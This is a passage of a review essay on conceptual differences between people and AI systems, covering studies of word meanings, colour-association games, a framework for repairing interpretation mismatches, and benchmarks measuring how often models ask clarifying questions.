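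*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes to supplement written principles with example cases that people from many cultures have decided. It quotes a warning from the Constitutional AI researchers that a model's reading of a very general principle, such as doing what is good for humanity, will vary by culture, language and era. Examples would at least fix what a rule means in the cases they cover. But people who agree about the examples may still extend them differently to new cases, and people from different backgrounds will sometimes decide the same case differently. If developers keep only the majority's decision, they will lose the same information that safety datasets lose. Recording who made each decision would let a machine learn several readings of a rule.

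The developers would then have to choose which reading applies. If a user asks for a story with nothing harmful in it, the machine should probably use the user's own concept of harm, and it can ask about doubtful cases. If a user wants instructions for a bomb and sincerely doesn't consider them harmful, the machine should understand what the user means by "harmful" and still refuse.

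## Finding and repairing differences in conversation

People can talk to one another even though their concepts differ, partly because many conversations depend only on which things a word refers to. People may also notice and correct misunderstandings as they go. If a machine could do the same, it wouldn't need a complete description of its user's concepts in advance.

### When the listener can't ask

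A survey gives people no chance to correct a misunderstanding. The US Census Bureau has asked people whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) describes a study from 2000 of how people understood this question. About half counted only puffs they inhaled, while the other half counted all puffs. For 23%, a cigarette counted only if they finished it, but for 54% a single puff was enough.

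Duan and Lupyan tested whether differences between people's concepts make communication fail. They first measured each person's *taxonomic bias*, the tendency to judge similarity by category instead of by habitat or other associations. Someone with a strong taxonomic bias would judge a lion to be more like a horse, which is also a mammal, than like an alligator. Among 80 people, those who favoured categories for animals also tended to favour them for artefacts, judging a train to be more like a motorcycle than like a platform, with a correlation of 0.33. This somewhat supports the idea that one weight per person could describe part of the variety in the Berkeley data, though evidently not most of it.

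They then had 48 people write three one-word cues for each of 20 words, such as "dark", "wings" and "nocturnal" for a bat. Another 154 people tried to guess the words. Pairs with more similar biases did slightly better. Each unit of difference multiplied the odds of a correct guess by 0.88, so a pair that would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed 47% of the time. The confidence interval for the coefficient (−0.13, the log of 0.88) runs from −0.26 to 0, so the data barely rule out no effect. Only the bias measured with artefacts predicted success, and similarity helped mainly when both people leaned towards categories.

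The guessers couldn't ask for another cue or check what a cue meant. Duan and Lupyan acknowledge that ordinary conversation allows this kind of repair, so differences in bias may matter even less there.

### How pairs settle on a code

*Shades of confusion* (Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) introduced the colour task that researchers later gave to language models. The 485 people in its first experiment chose a colour for each word twice and rated how strongly they expected others to share their choices. The average rating for each word had a correlation of 0.88 with actual agreement. People knew that most others would choose the same colour for "lemon" but not for "fairness".

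Someone can know that people disagree about the colour of fairness without knowing whether their own choice is rare, so this need not conflict with the Berkeley finding that people are poor at telling which of their own answers are unusual. People may also have used their own uncertainty as a clue, because they disagreed with one another mostly on the words for which they changed their own answers (a correlation of 0.81). That clue would help people notice referential ambiguity, but it wouldn't help Ben, who is quite sure that penguins are like whales.

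In the second experiment, 107 pairs played a game. Both players saw the same four words, and one sent a colour to show which word they had in mind. The other guessed the word, with a 25% chance of being right by luck. After each guess, the guesser learned the right word and the sender learned what the guesser had chosen. Each pair played six rounds of eight words and swapped roles between rounds.

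| Words | Correct in first round | Correct in last round |
|---|---|---|
| people mostly agree on the colour | 67% | 91% |
| people often disagree on the colour | 54% | 78% |

The players also chose colours privately before and after the game. Their choices became more alike for the words they had played with but hardly changed for other words. The player who sent colours second adapted more and ended up closer to their partner's original choices than to their own.

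So people can overcome different associations within a few exchanges. But players in this game learned of every mistake immediately, which seldom happens in conversation. They also needed only a code that worked for four words at a time, so two people who settle on green for "fairness" can still disagree about how to divide a bonus.

People can point at a penguin to check whether they mean the same thing by the word. In Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer argues that disagreements become harder to resolve this way as words become more abstract.

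### Correcting a machine's interpretation

In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) propose a way for people and machines to find and correct such differences while working together. In their main example, someone asks an AI system to make a science-camp poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text. Either poster could satisfy the request as worded.

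They call each party's interpretation of the request a *frame*. A frame covers only what matters for the task, and its main parts are:

| Part of the frame | Example for the poster |
|---|---|
| attributes | colour, lettering, imagery, amount of text |
| values | bright colours, rounded letters, cartoons |
| relations | larger letters need more space between them |
| constraints | pictures must be scientifically accurate |
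| priorities | readability matters more than novelty |

A frame also includes a broader framing, such as treating the poster as a birthday invitation or a museum display. The system's frame might lack an attribute, in this case the amount of text, or have the wrong value for the right attribute. If the person just asks for something "less childish", the system may change the colours, which were fine, and leave the text alone.

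The framework lists 34 *moves* for finding or correcting a mismatch. Some change the system's information, for example by telling it that people will see the poster from across a school hallway. Others change how it reasons, for example by suggesting that it think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party. A person can also edit the frame directly by adding an attribute or changing a priority.

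To illustrate a full repair, Subramonyam and colleagues take a system that writes quiz questions from textbook passages. Teachers had found that it was bad at identifying what to focus on. Suppose it produces a trivial question about the form in which solar energy reaches Earth. The repair could go like this:

1. The system shows what it counts as "important", such as how often a name appears, how unusual the words are and where a sentence comes in the passage.
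2. The teacher removes the frequency of names and the unusual words.
3. The teacher asks what a student would need to understand to apply the mechanism of energy transfer to a new problem. The system adds cause and effect to its list.
4. The teacher gives cause and effect more weight, and the system writes a new question about how solar energy helps drive the climate.

Nobody has tried this repair with teachers. Subramonyam and colleagues built the framework from earlier research, more than 200 hours of discussion, and examples from existing systems, and they report no user test. They also acknowledge that the problem they diagnosed in the quiz system may not have caused its bad questions. Their paper gives designers a useful vocabulary but offers no evidence that these moves work better than rewriting the prompt.

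### Enough agreement for the task

Subramonyam and colleagues aim for *task-sufficient alignment*, in which the person and the machine may still have different frames, but the differences don't affect the outcome of the task.

Suppose a keeper asks a machine to house the zoo's penguins with similar animals. The machine estimates a 60% chance that the keeper means other birds and a 40% chance that they mean sea animals. If a wrong move wastes two hours, choosing the birds without asking wastes an average of 0.4 × 120, or 48 minutes, so a one-minute question is clearly worthwhile. But if the machine only has to order fish for the penguins, it will place the same order whichever animals the keeper thinks are similar, so asking about similarity would not help, however unsure the machine is about the keeper's concept.

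This goal is sensible and much easier than matching everything in a person's head. It also explains how Ana and Ben can talk about penguins for years without noticing that they differ. But it's hard to know when alignment is sufficient. Subramonyam and colleagues describe the gap between two frames as a list of differences, one for each part of the frame, and give no rule for deciding when the list is short enough. The machine also needs some idea of what a difference is before it can judge whether that difference matters. A harmless difference may become important later, when the designer moves from choosing colours to setting letter sizes, for example.

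### Noticing that something needs repair

A repair begins when someone notices signs of a mismatch, such as a poster full of unwanted cartoons. Many mismatches leave no signs, and people usually assume that others share their concepts, as the Berkeley participants did.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details, such as the time period or a technical term, from questions given to AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. The resulting reports met the original need less well, but the sources they cited supported their claims about as well as before. Checking the sources would therefore not show a reader that the report had answered a different question from the one they had in mind.

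Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the machine should show its interpretation without waiting for the person to complain. However, a model's description of its interpretation may not match what determines its output. They accept this, and treat the description as a tool for discussion, not as a readout of the model's internal workings. Editing the description can still have an effect if the system uses the edited version as input for its next attempt, but the person may be correcting something that had little to do with the original mistake.

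A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because it computes its answer only from the features it displays. For other systems, designers could change one item in the frame and check whether the output changes accordingly. If the teacher removes name frequency from the list and the questions still focus on the most common names, the list is misleading.

A frame is made of words, so the person and the machine may understand even an accurate one differently. Someone who asks for a "playful" poster could approve a frame containing the word "playful" and still get cartoons they didn't want. Showing example posters would be safer, and the framework includes moves for giving examples of what the person does and doesn't want.

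### Whether models ask when they should

The machine could also ask what the person means, but older models hardly ever did. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year given. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when given an ambiguous question to answer, no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. That is partly right, but most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% overstates how well they recognised ambiguity.

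Later models ask more often, though they differ greatly. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models were given workplace tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. More questions aren't always better. In *LHAW* (2026), another test with missing information, an AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked any.

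Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *PersonaCUABench*. They gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 74 tasks on websites, such as comparing products or sending an email. A language model played 44 users, who put the original instructions in their own words and answered any questions. On average, the models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the users' versions. The models asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and just 24% of those concerned something the user had left out.

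Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so asking more didn't help. Showing it a profile of the user didn't recover the loss either. These profiles described things like age, education and spending habits, so we can't infer much from this result about personal models fitted to someone's own judgments.

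Most of the lost points came after the user had mentioned the requirement. In 60% of the cases where a model did worse with the user's version, it tried to do what the user had asked but got something wrong. One user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's special offers, and the model suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The user rated this two out of five. The model may have had a different concept of a simple dinner, or it may have been careless, and the researchers' categories don't distinguish between the two. In another 11% of cases, the user had asked the model to stop before the final step, and the scoring counted this as a failure. The users were simulated, so real people might misunderstand the models more or less often.

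Training may improve the questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask for clarification either asked about everything or asked vague questions. They propose to reward a model for a question according to

log P(right answer | request, user's reply) − log P(right answer | request),

where a separate, unchanging model supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A vague question that leaves the probability at 0.2 earns nothing. The method also rewards the model for asking only when a request is ambiguous. But it needs training examples with a known right answer, and for a request like "make it playful", the right answer depends on who is asking.

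These tests mostly concern missing information, such as a year or a company's name. A request to house penguins with "similar animals" leaves out no obvious detail, so the keeper may think it is clear and the machine may treat it as clear. A machine could therefore become very good at asking for missing details without ever asking what the keeper means by "similar".

The machine would also have to choose the right kind of question. It could ask the keeper whether the penguins should go with the chickens or the seals, which would settle the matter in a few seconds. Asking for a definition of "similar" might not help much, since people's definitions are a weak guide to their choices. To choose the question about penguins, the machine would need to have learned that people disagree about them, which it could do from data that record each person's judgments separately.
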